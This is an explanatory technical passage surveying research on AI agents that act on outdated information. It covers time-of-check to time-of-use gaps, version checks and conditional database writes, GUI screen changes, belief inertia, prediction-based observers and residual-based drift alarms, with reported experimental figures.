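Something an agent has checked can change before the agent acts on it. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for it in 66 tasks from simulated banking, travel, chat and office software. In 56 of them, one tool call read something that a later call relied on. In the chat software, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the two calls. An agent that waits for a person's approval may act hours after it read the facts.

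If a record changes at random λ times per hour on average, the chance of at least one change during a gap of t hours is:

1 − e^(−λt)

If a record changes at random, once an hour on average, the chance that it changes in the 1.70 seconds between an agent reading it and updating it is about 0.05%. For an agent that makes 1,000 such updates a day, this would happen roughly once every two days. If the agent waits an hour for approval before an update, the chance rises to 63%.

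Shortening the gap therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tool calls into single tools, so the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. This cut the gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, but it works only when no judgement is needed between the calls. Their other remedies did little. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53, and an automatic search for risky pairs of tools found at most 25% of the vulnerable tasks.

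### Whether agents look again

An agent could protect itself by rereading a fact just before relying on it. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. Their program waited until the agent had seen a value, changed it in the database at the agent's next relevant request, and left the original page open for the agent to revisit.

In one task, the agent booked a clinic appointment whose location changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 cases when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. It succeeded in 2 of 16 when the page included a reminder to verify the location and a link to the record, and in 15 of 16 when the page displayed the current location. Unlike Kraishan's reminder, which also failed, this one linked to the right page, so having no way to check can't fully explain the failures.

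The other task was to approve an insurance claim after the policy's limit had changed. Opus 5 reread the policy without being told to and was right in all 10 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 1 of 10, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When the approval page showed the current policy, Sonnet 5 was right in 9 cases and Gemini in 5. The instructions for this task mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have led Opus 5 to check, but the other two models had the same instructions. All three models have newer successors. The rates are uncertain with so few cases, but the same model can evidently check in one task and not in another.

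A monitor that reads only the log can't detect a change the log doesn't record. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that if a change never reaches an agent's stored beliefs, checking those beliefs against each other won't expose it. In its example, an agent remembers a contact's phone number from an earlier task, but the number now belongs to someone else. Only a new query to the live system can reveal this. A 40-task benchmark in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) isolates a similar problem within a single task. Its program lets the agent read an altered file and then restores the original, so the outdated text remains in the agent's log.

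Every query takes time, so an agent can't recheck everything. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) describes an agent that scores how much each of its beliefs needs checking. If the highest score passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, it checks that belief and then revises its plan. Each check uses a step the agent could have spent on the task. An agent writing to a database can catch outdated information with less work.

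### Version numbers and conditional writes

Many databases and web services keep a version number for each record and increase it whenever the record changes. If the agent's snapshot is from version 17 and the record is now at version 18, the record has changed since the agent read it. The difference between the two numbers is a residual without noise, like a mismatch in file counts.

A program could read the version again and then write if it still matches, but this leaves a gap between the second reading and the write. A conditional write closes the gap by sending the condition along with the change:

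`UPDATE snapshots SET published = true WHERE id = 42 AND version = 17`

The database tests the condition and makes the change as one indivisible step. If the version is no longer 17, the database changes nothing and reports that it updated zero records.

The condition can also be about the facts that justify the action:

`UPDATE snapshots SET published = true WHERE id = 42 AND validation = 'passed' AND published = false`

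This command ignores the version, so it still succeeds if an auditor has added a note to the record. It fails if the validation result has changed.

### Three checks on the same changes

Zheng and colleagues compared these two kinds of condition with a stricter one that blocks the write if anything in the system has changed. They used sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file, granting a role and publishing a snapshot. For each operation, they paired changes that make the action unsafe with changes that leave it safe.

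They ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and timed each change to fall exactly between the check and the write. They tested each check with 3,520 scripted attempts, including 1,600 with a harmful change and 1,600 with a harmless one. A separate program then inspected the database's record of what had happened. The first three result columns of the table show the results of applying the checks to the snapshot.

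| Check | Validation changes to "failed" | Audit entry on the snapshot | Note saved elsewhere | Harmless changes blocked | Attempts that ended safely and successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global check: has anything changed? | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check: has this record changed? | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check: do the conditions for the action still hold? | Blocks | Allows | Allows | 0% | 74.4% |

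None of the three checks allowed an unsafe write in this test. Without a check, 45.5% of attempts ended in one. The rate was the same when the agent reread the record in a separate step before writing, because the change always came after the second reading. When changes came at random times, this separate reading allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts.

The 80% figure depends on the mixture of harmless changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, most of which were to the record itself. In busier tests with random timing, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. The version check therefore suits records that people seldom edit, since it would repeatedly stop the agent on a record that other programs constantly update for unrelated reasons.

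Zheng and colleagues also collected 3,456 proposals from three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B). Each proposal named an action, a record, the version the model expected and the model's confidence. They ran the same stored proposals through every check, so differences between the checks could not come from the models giving different answers. The checks ranked in the same order as in the scripted test.

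Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, reached a similar result with a proposed refund of £80 under a limit of £100. While the agent waits for approval, the customer's display name may change, the limit may fall to £90 or £50, or a colleague may already have paid the refund. Each change raises a version number, but only the £50 limit and the duplicate payment should stop the refund. In their simulations, a rule that made the agent replan after any version change caused needless replanning in all 84,000 cases where the original action was still safe. Rechecking the action's conditions instead caused no needless replanning and let no invalid action through. However, the 84,000 cases repeat only six distinct situations, and the same hand-written rules were used both as the conditions and to judge the results. The result therefore shows that the method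 works if the conditions are complete.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when they are incomplete, using five dangers that their conditions did not mention:

- the approval for granting a role has expired
- somebody has already published a newer snapshot
- another replacement of the same password or key has begun
- a new job has started to use the file that the agent is about to delete
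- the shared allowance of computing workers has run out

The condition check let all five through in every trial. The global check and the version check stopped the first three, because those changes modified the agent's record, but missed the new job and the exhausted allowance, which the database stored in other tables. A version check thus gives some protection against dangers nobody foresaw, though it raises many false alarms, while a condition check protects only against dangers that somebody listed. A runtime could reasonably require both before an irreversible action on a record that rarely changes.

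Adding the missing condition is sometimes harder than it looks. Zheng and colleagues extended the deletion command so that it also searched the other table for jobs using the file. This worked when the job's entry was already saved. When the job saved its entry while the deletion was starting, the command used a slightly older view of that table and deleted the file in all 100 trials. Making both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else reduced unsafe deletions to zero and raised the typical deletion time only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. But this works only if every program that can start using a file locks the file's record first.

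A conditional write also can't check facts stored in another system. If the refund limit is in a separate policy service, changing it doesn't change the order's version number. Zheng and colleagues simulated this by checking permission in one place and writing in another. The check missed revocations that happened between the two steps, and 9.1% of all attempts ended in an unsafe write.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes a program that ties each approved action to the permissions and policies that justified it and checks them again when the action takes effect. The program stopped all 4,403 actions that had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 that were still valid. On an outside test suite that included conditions the program did not represent, 25% of the attack scenarios still ended in an invalid action.

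### Where the expected version comes from

A version check compares the record's current version with the one the agent saw. The runtime can get the version the agent saw from its own log or from the model's proposal. Zheng and colleagues tried both on the stored proposals and found that the check allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it used the model's number, and in none when it used the runtime's.

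The models sometimes wrote a different version number from the one they had been shown. Phi-4-mini did so in 43.7% of its proposals, and its unsafe rate was 14.7%. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly copied the number correctly, and their unsafe rates were at most 1.1%.

Suppose the agent reads the snapshot at version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. The validation result then changes to "failed", which raises the record to version 18. The database compares 18 with 18, finds no difference and publishes the snapshot. If the proposal had used the number from the runtime's log, the database would have compared 18 with 17 and rejected the write. The model can also cause a false alarm by writing 16 when nothing has changed, which makes the database block a safe action.

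A residual computed from the agent's own memory is unreliable because the model has to reproduce a number from its context, and any error can hide a real change or look like one. Other checks have the same problem. Before an agent moves files, for example, the runtime should count them itself rather than ask the agent how many there were.

### Stated confidence as an alarm

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, agents were not reliably less confident when their information was out of date, so a runtime could not use stated confidence to decide which actions to check. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen safe proposal has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Perfect separation scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Across all the models and runs, the scores lay between 0.40 and 0.57, and models with 27 and 31 billion parameters did no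 better than the small ones. Stated confidence also varied little, with 87% of proposals in the top tenth of the scale.

Better models probably won't solve this. The change that makes the action unsafe happens after the agent reads the record, so the model has no information about it and can't adjust its confidence in response. At most, a model could learn which kinds of record change often and assign lower confidence to those.

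The message a model receives after a block affects how often it tries again. Zheng and colleagues took 1,839 blocked proposals for which trying again was never safe and varied this message. When the models were told only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, they tried again in 48.2% of cases. Supplying the current record lowered this to 26.6%. Also telling them that a condition for the action had failed lowered it to 5.2%, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6%. The runtime should therefore report why it blocked the write, but it must also check the next attempt.

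### Screens and web pages

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. A screen has no version number to check, and it can change during the long gap between screenshot and action, while the model interprets the image. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found that this gap averaged 6.51 seconds, ranging from 3.2 to 13.2. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) gives 3 to 5 seconds as typical. The agent also misses anything that appears and disappears between two screenshots.

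*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built web pages and five real websites. Some pages changed their layout, for example when a late-loading advertisement pushes a button out of place. Others changed a value, such as a ticket price that rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600. The rest involved something that expires, such as a one-time password.

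Every agent failed every case with a changed value or an expired step. Three agents handled the layout changes because they find a button by its identity in the page's code, so their clicks still reach it after it moves. A click at fixed coordinates hits whatever is there now. Finding the button by its identity doesn't help when the button stays in place and the price beside it changes.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents. While the model plans, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and dimensions. Just before the action, a program checks these records and, if it finds any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user. The share of cases in which the agent acted on an outdated page fell from 100% to 0%, with ten runs per case. A warning in the agent's instructions made no difference. The check adds less than 0.05 seconds per step and leaves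 a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning.

This works much like the global check on a database and has the same weakness. Advertisements and live widgets change constantly, and each relevant change can cancel a harmless action. The 0% figure covers only mistaken actions, so an agent that cancelled every purchase would also score 0%.

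Xu's method compares screenshots instead of page code, checking both the area around the click and the rest of the screen against the earlier screenshot. It therefore misses invisible changes, such as a button that looks the same but now leads somewhere else, and stops the agent for visible changes that are irrelevant. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with and without this check on 49 tasks with moving web pages. The agent succeeded 33.3% of the time with the check and 39.5% without it. The losses were mostly on tasks with live dashboards or brief notifications.

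### Deciding when to look again

Su and colleagues built a system, NightWatch, that tries to judge whether a change matters. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters watches the screen at ten frames per second and answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog box has appeared or whether the button the agent wants is still there. It never chooses an action. Ordinary code compares its answers with thresholds and can intervene in three ways:

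- interrupt the large model's reasoning when an error, a dialog box or a different page appears
- void a finished action when its target has gone, changed or become covered
- wake the agent for its next look once the screen has settled, instead of after a fixed pause

In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. The watcher estimated a 97% chance that the target had gone, which was above the 80% threshold, so the code discarded the click.

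The wake rule is the hardest to get right, because a page can pause halfway through loading. Su and colleagues trained the watcher on recordings that showed whether the screen changed again within the next second, and set a threshold of 99%. In a test on moments shortly after an action with no visible effect, the rule woke the agent on 93.4% of screens that had finished changing and woke it too early in 1 of 201 other cases.

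On 100 desktop tasks, NightWatch reduced the share of steps with an outdated action from 17.4% to 8.3%, and the share of premature looks from 9.6% to 2.6%. Time spent outside the large model's reasoning fell by a third, while task success stayed about the same. On the 49 moving web pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with one large model and stayed at 34.7% with a smaller one.

The rise in success is weak evidence. A separate set of runs with the ordinary fixed pause scored only 33.3%, so chance and small differences in set-up can change the success rate by more than the reported gain. The effect on outdated actions is clearer. When Su and colleagues switched off the rule that voids actions, the share of clicks and similar actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

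If the screen changes faster than the model can respond, every observation is out of date before the agent can use it, however often the agent looks. Su and colleagues report this for the fastest games and notifications. For slower pages, Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could offer an equivalent of the conditional write. The agent would submit a click with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would carry out the click only if the condition still held. Some web services already let a program attach a version condition to a change it sends directly. If an agent can use either such a service or the same company's website, the service is safer for actions that are hard to undo.

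## Asking the agent to predict the result before it looks

Version checks and conditional writes protect an agent from changes it hasn't seen, but they don't stop it from ignoring correct information that it received on time. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *Seeing Isn't Believing* and tried to prevent it with a text-based observer, in which the agent writes down what it expected, compares that with what it saw and revises its belief.

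### Seeing the knife and still looking for it

Most of the analysis uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household with tasks such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. In one example, an agent goes to a table, and the simulator lists a knife among the objects there. The agent's next thought is that it still needs to find a knife, so it goes to search a drawer.

Wang and colleagues counted the runs in which an agent ignored an observation like this. An agent with no extra training did so in 20% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones. After fine-tuning on expert examples, the figures were 77% and 7%, and after reinforcement learning they were 70% and 7%. Failed runs probably last longer, which gives the agent more observations to overlook, so part of the difference may be a result of failure rather than its cause.

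### Reading a belief from two logits

To find out what an agent believed, Wang and colleagues appended a yes-or-no question to its history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then read the model's logits for "yes" and "no", which are the scores it converts into probabilities for the next word. The difference shows which answer the model leans towards:

s(history, question) = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

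Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the facts are. To correct for this, they asked the same question with no history and subtracted the result:

β = s(history, question) − s(no history, question)

The sign of β was reversed when the true answer was "no", so a positive value always means a correct belief. The question is added to a separate copy of the agent's history, so it doesn't have to affect what the agent does next.

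The correction can make the method count a correct answer as a wrong belief. Suppose the key is in the box, and the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 0.5 with the history and by 1.2 without it. The model would correctly answer "yes", but β is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which counts as a wrong belief. This happens because the method measures how far the history has moved the model towards or away from the truth, rather than which answer the model would give.

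In 100 test cases, the method agreed with the agent's next written thought 96% of the time when that thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes". This agreement shows that two outputs of the same model match, but not that the belief determines the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of an agent in a simple grid world, found that task-relevant information can remain available to a model even when the model acts badly.

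### A wrong belief that outlasts the evidence

Wang and colleagues then collected 100 cases in which trained agents had ignored an observation, and measured the agents' belief about the overlooked fact before the action, after the action was added to the history, and after the result arrived. The value was close to zero at first, then clearly negative. It rose a little after the result arrived but stayed negative, a pattern they call belief inertia.

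The last measurement is unsurprising because the cases were selected for the agent's failure to use the result. The second is more informative because it shows that the wrong belief formed as soon as the agent acted. The observation then barely changed that belief, as in an observer with a gain close to zero or the lander that rejected a correct altitude reading.

But the wrong belief may not have been very firm. The average values were all between about −0.4 and 0.1, and a logit difference of −0.4 shifts even odds only to 60:40 in favour of the wrong answer. Individual cases may have been more extreme.

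When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, which included the contrary observation, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia, so a long history doesn't explain the problem.

Another test added a description of the true state to the history. The belief values became positive and the success rate rose markedly, both for agents trained on examples and for those trained by reinforcement learning. So the agents could complete many of these tasks when given the right information in a form they used. But the description can include facts the agent never observed, which may account for some of the improvement.

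### An observer made of text

The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the same three steps as the observer on the leaking water tank:

| Step | Water tank, gain 0.5 | Agent looking for a knife |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | The level should be 105 cm | What the agent expected to find at the table |
| Verify | The gauge reads 104, so the residual is −1 | Whether the observation confirms or contradicts this |
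| Update | The new estimate is 104.5 cm | A new summary, such as "There is a knife on the coffee table" |

The agent carries the summary into the next step, where it replaces most of the log.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld and two other simulated environments, VirtualHome (household activities) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). The table shows some of the results, all on types of tasks that the trained agents had not practised. ReAct is a common design in which an agent writes a thought before each action.

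| Agent | Environment | Number of tasks | Success without the method | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 with ReAct, no training | ALFWorld | 134 | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | ALFWorld | 134 | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on examples | VirtualHome | 125 | 20.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on examples | ScienceWorld | 161 | 13.7% | 45.3% |

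The gain in the first row is about three tasks, which could easily be chance. In the last row, completed tasks rose from 22 to 73. Across all comparisons, agents gained an average of 3.3 points when they only received new instructions and 10.4 points when they also trained with the method.

The larger gains for trained agents have several possible causes. These agents practised both summarising their surroundings and comparing expectations with results, and they worked from a short summary instead of a long log. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues tested a rival method, MEM1, which also compresses the history but doesn't predict or compare results. MEM1 completed 64.9% of the unseen ScienceWorld tasks, while their own method completed 70.8%, so compression probably explains much but not all of the benefit.

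More thinking alone didn't help. When DeepSeek V3.2 was instructed to reflect several times, it used more reasoning tokens than with Estimate-Verify-Update but scored 46.3% on ALFWorld, slightly less than the ordinary ReAct agent. Estimate-Verify-Update can also save computation. With Qwen2.5-3B, it reduced average tokens per task from 1,213 to 893, because the agent read less history and finished in fewer turns.

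### A prediction written after the answer

Wang and colleagues describe the estimate as a prediction that the agent makes before it processes the new observation. Their equation for it is:

E(t) ~ π( · | B(t−1), a(t−1), o(t))

The model π writes the estimate E from its previous belief B, its last action a and the new observation o, so the result is already in its input when it writes down what it expected.

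The conference version has the same equation, and the prompts match it, so the equation is less likely to be a slip. The prompts have the agent analyse its last action and the observation in a single passage, which covers what it expected to see, what it saw and whether the two agree. In the worked example, the agent reports that it went to the coffee table "expecting to see if a knife there" and that the observation confirms this expectation, but finding no knife would have confirmed it equally well.

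A prediction that has seen the answer produces no usable residual. Let p be an honest prediction and o the real reading, so the honest residual is o − p. If the predictor sees o first and moves its prediction a fraction c of the way towards it, the residual becomes:

o − [p + c(o − p)] = (1 − c)(o − p)

With c = 0.8, the tank's first residual of −1 shrinks to −0.2, and with c = 1 every residual is zero, whether or not the tank is leaking. If c were always 0.8, an engineer could lower the threshold, because the ordinary noise would shrink by the same factor. But nobody knows c for a language model, and it may change from one step to the next.

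Wang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the agent used the result when it wrote its estimates. In the 100 difficult cases, the agent's belief moved towards the truth as soon as it had written the estimate, before it wrote the comparison. A prediction made without the result contains no new evidence, so there is no obvious reason why it would correct a wrong belief.

The method can still improve an agent's decisions, because it makes the agent consider the latest observation before acting. It also did better than a version that only repeated the observation before stating a belief, so the comparison seems to help even in hindsight. But when the agent says a result "confirms" its expectation, a runtime shouldn't take that as evidence that nothing is wrong.

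The agent can write its prediction in the same message as the tool call, and the runtime can save it before executing the call, so the prediction is recorded before the agent sees the result. This adds a few words to the message and requires no extra call to the model.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes BlackSwan, a system that enforces this order for actions that change something. The model must first predict what the action will achieve, then list specific ways it could be wrong. Only then can the model look for evidence, using actions that change nothing, and it must give a verdict on every item on the list. The system blocks the action if any item is confirmed. For example, an agent splitting a dinner bill might check the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled. Asking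 how the split could be wrong gives the agent a reason to look for such a message.

BlackSwan completed 84.7% of the harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, while the same model without checks completed 58.4%. The best rival, which looks for evidence that supports an action, reached 69.8%. The systems differ in more than the order of their steps, so the order may explain only part of the gain. BlackSwan also lets an action proceed if it can't settle a suspicion in advance, such as whether the network will fail during the call, so the runtime still needs a read-back afterwards.

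### One model as both predictor and judge

Even an honest prediction is of little use if it isn't reliably compared with the result. In Estimate-Verify-Update, one model writes the prediction, reads the observation and judges whether they match. If the model misreads the observation, the same error will probably affect its judgment of the match. A wrong belief can also go undetected if the model makes a vague prediction or interprets the prediction generously afterwards.

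One option is to make the judgement in a separate prompt. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), a reviewer receives a single step: what the agent saw, did and predicted, and what the environment returned. The reviewer can also decide that a prediction isn't checkable. Reviewing one step at a time keeps the agent's long history and plans from influencing the verdict, but if the same model does the reviewing, it may still repeat the misreading.

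A program can check a prediction against the result if the prediction has a fixed form. Before a database update, the agent could predict that exactly one row will change, and the runtime could compare that number with the count the database returns. This works like the read-back in the file-moving example, except that the agent supplies the expected value, so if it misunderstands the command, its prediction can reflect the same misunderstanding.

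Another approach avoids written predictions. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) calculates how improbable a tool's reply is according to the model itself:

S = −(1/n) log P(reply | context)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply. If the model gives each token a probability of 50%, S is 0.69, and at 5% it is 3.0. The study calculates S twice, once with only the tool's description as context and once with the full history. A failed call can look unusual given the description alone, but a well-formed reply that contradicts earlier results may look unusual only when the history is included.

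This score comes from arithmetic on the model's probabilities, so the agent can't explain it away in its reasoning. But setting a threshold is hard because the scores shift as a conversation gets longer. The study therefore compares each score with the score at the same step in a fault-free run of the same task, and a live system doesn't have such a run.

Engineers can also track the agent's beliefs in a separate program instead of relying on the language model. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that track where objects could be and answer the agent's queries. If an egg could be in any of four places, each starts with a probability of 25%. When the agent searches the fridge and finds no egg, the program automatically sets the fridge to zero and raises the other three to 33% each, a correction that a language model could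 skip.

Combined with a check for invalid actions, these programs helped every agent tested, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little in the two environments it had almost mastered. But Kumar and colleagues had to write a separate program for each environment, using their knowledge of the game's rules. For example, in one task the egg was in the garbage can, which the program listed as a possible place because the game's rules did.

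### Rules that evidence can refute

A failed prediction can mean that the agent is wrong about the current state or about how its environment works. An agent may know exactly where a mug is but not what it takes to cool it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built a system that keeps these two kinds of belief apart. It stores each belief about how the environment works as a rule:

condition C and action A ⇒ result Y

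The system starts with no rules. Before each action, a language model predicts the result. If the real result differs, the system forms one or more hypotheses and settles what each one predicts before testing it. A mismatch counts only if it comes from the environment's output, not the agent's summary of it. Ordinary code decides what counts as evidence, so the model doesn't judge its own predictions.

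In environments with many short tasks, a rule can influence decisions only after it has held in at least two tasks and for at least two objects. At least one of these successes must come from a decision that the rule didn't influence. Otherwise a rule could gather support just by steering the agent towards situations that fit it. When a rule fails, the system either narrows it to the cases that the remaining evidence supports, suspends it or discards it.

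In one ALFWorld task, an agent without learned rules stood at a countertop with a mug and tried to cool it with a fridge on the other side of the kitchen. It predicted that the mug would become cool, but the simulator returned "Nothing happens." The agent ran out of steps before completing the task. EvoBelief had already learned from examples with bread and lettuce that the agent has to stand at the open fridge to cool an item, so it went there first and finished in ten steps.

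With Claude Haiku 4.5, EvoBelief completed 66.4% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 42.5% without its learned rules. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 76.1% and 44.8%. When all the agents could also look up records of earlier tasks, EvoBelief's lead over the best rival was only 9.7 points with Haiku and 4.5 points with GPT-5.4, so those records provide some of the same knowledge as the rules.

A second experiment tested whether the system notices when a rule stops being true. In a series of 40 small puzzles, the key that opened a door changed without warning after the twentieth puzzle. In the two main versions, EvoBelief solved 62% and 78% of the puzzles before the change, and 95% and 82% after it. The failures led it to discard the old rule and experiment until it found a new one. Without learned rules, the system solved almost none of the puzzles before or after the change.

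These environments are simulated and give clear results. Wang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that actions with random effects would need statistical tests instead of simple counts. For example, a database write that succeeds 95% of the time will occasionally fail and appear to contradict a correct rule. Experiments on real systems can also be costly or impossible to undo.

### How sure the agent was

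Failed predictions don't always indicate a problem. An agent searching ten drawers for a knife will find most of them empty, and an alarm at every empty drawer would be useless. The agent's stated certainty could be used to weight each failed written prediction, much as a normalised residual scales an error by its standard deviation. A missing folder whose existence the agent had marked as "confirmed" would then count for much more than an empty drawer where it had thought a knife was "possible".

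In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to state their certainty. One model maintains a list of claims about the environment and gives each claim one of seven certainty labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model chooses the next action using only the goal, the claims and the latest observation. During training, a third model judges whether the claims are correct and whether each update is logical.

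In three kinds of text adventure, agents based on Qwen3-4B completed 79.3% of tasks on average, compared with 74.0% for an agent that Singh and colleagues trained to choose actions directly. The lead was larger with Qwen2.5-3B (72.8% against 58.3%) and smaller on ALFWorld (30.7% against 27.9%). When Singh and colleagues allowed only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", the Qwen3-4B average fell to 65.3%, so the intermediate labels helped the agents choose actions.

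The labels are not yet accurate enough for an alarm. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a task to 0.28 after 14 steps. Giving every claim a probability of 50% would score better, at 0.25, although they describe their result as better than chance. Part of the problem may be that the conversion treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, so an agent that answers "unknown" gets the worst possible score if the claim is true.

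### Stopping training runs that have lost track

Wrong beliefs can also harm an agent's training. Reinforcement learning often rewards a run only at the end, based on whether it succeeded. If an agent asks good questions at first, then loses track and repeats itself until it fails, training can discourage the good questions along with the repetition.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, use −log b(s*) to measure how far a belief b is from the true state s*. This is zero if the agent is certain of the truth, 0.69 if it gives the truth a probability of 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. They assume that an agent makes larger mistakes in updating its belief when that belief is further from the truth. Under this and some technical assumptions, they prove that beyond a certain distance the agent can no longer expect to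 make progress. They call this region a belief trap.

Their method, T3, ends a training run when the agent seems to have entered the trap. Since nobody can measure the distance directly, they use a different warning sign for each task:

- When guessing a hidden number, the agent makes a guess that earlier answers have already ruled out.
- When identifying a hidden circuit, it fails to eliminate any candidate for three turns.
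- When solving a riddle with yes-or-no questions, it gets the answer "unknown" five times in a row.
- When working out somebody's taste in films, its estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row.

With Qwen2.5-7B and PPO, a common training algorithm, T3 raised accuracy on the circuit task from 61.7% to 77.8%. Across all tasks and three training algorithms, the changes ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 41 points. A model with 3 billion parameters benefited only a little.

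Some of the gain comes from shorter runs. Ending circuit runs at random, with a 10% chance at each step, raised accuracy to 69.0%. With a 50% chance at each step, accuracy fell to 13.2%, because most runs ended before the agent had learned anything useful.

Some of these signs could also trigger alerts while an agent is working. For example, if an agent has learned that a hidden number contains no 7 and then guesses 4715, a simple program can detect the contradiction from the log without asking the agent what it believes. The sign for film preferences couldn't be used this way because it requires the true answer, which is available only in training.

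## A statistical alarm on the gap between expected and retrieved evidence

A written prediction is hard to compare with a tool's result because both are text. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) turns both into lists of numbers so that an ordinary program can calculate the residual between them at every step. This method is closer to a Kalman filter than a text-based observer is, but unlike the filter, it doesn't estimate its own uncertainty.

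### From text to a residual

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network assigns to a text. If we treat each list as an arrow in space, the arrows for texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 when the arrows point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

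Or's test agent works on questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset whose questions require facts from several passages. At each step the agent searches for a passage and updates a vector that summarises its reasoning so far. The monitor uses this state vector as the prediction of the next passage's embedding and calculates three quantities:

distance: ν = 1 − cos(angle between state vector and passage embedding)

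energy: e = ν² / S

drift score: D = average of the last three energies

The constant S reflects how large the distances normally are. The alarm goes off when D exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores from normal runs.

Suppose distances in normal runs average 0.40, S is 0.16 and the threshold is 1.25. The distance is 0.40 at steps 1 and 2. At step 5, the search tool starts returning passages on the wrong subject.

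| Step | Distance | Energy | Drift score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.97 | no |
| 4 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 1.00 | no |
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.32 | 1.11 | no |
| 6 | 0.44 | 1.21 | 1.21 | no |
| 7 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 1.30 | yes |

S never changes, whereas the divisor in a Kalman filter grows with the uncertainty of the prediction. Dividing by S doesn't affect the alarm, because the threshold comes from scores divided by the same number. The monitor therefore can't allow for larger distances when the agent moves on to a new part of the question.

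### A search tool with the wrong query

Or's experiment had 120 episodes of 30 steps each. From step 5 onwards, the search tool received a query from a different HotpotQA question. The passages it returned were real and well formed, so this was a quiet failure.

The baseline agent kept updating its state with whatever it retrieved. The other agent had a controller that could respond to an alarm in three ways: switch to another way of retrieving evidence (tool fallback), let new passages change the state less (gain modulation), or return towards an earlier state (rollback). The controller was also tested with each response removed.

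| Version | Episodes with an alarm | Recovered after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7% | 0% |
| Full controller | 79% | 3% |
| Without rollback | 100% | 11% |
| Without gain modulation | 100% | 19% |
| Without tool fallback | 78% | 0% |

With the full controller, the alarm came 7.81 steps after the fault on average. The agent was a test bed that Or had not optimised for answering questions. The results don't include its accuracy, so they don't show how many wrong answers such an alarm would prevent.

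They also don't include the share of healthy episodes with a false alarm, which depends on how the threshold was set. If the 95th percentile refers to single steps, 5% of healthy scores exceed it, and a 30-step episode has 28 scores. Assuming the distances at different steps are independent, between 40% and 76% of healthy episodes would contain a false alarm, a wide range because neighbouring scores share some steps. A detection rate of 79% would then mean little. If the percentile refers to the highest score in each episode, only 5% of healthy episodes would contain a false alarm, and 79% would be a good result.

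### How adaptation hides the fault

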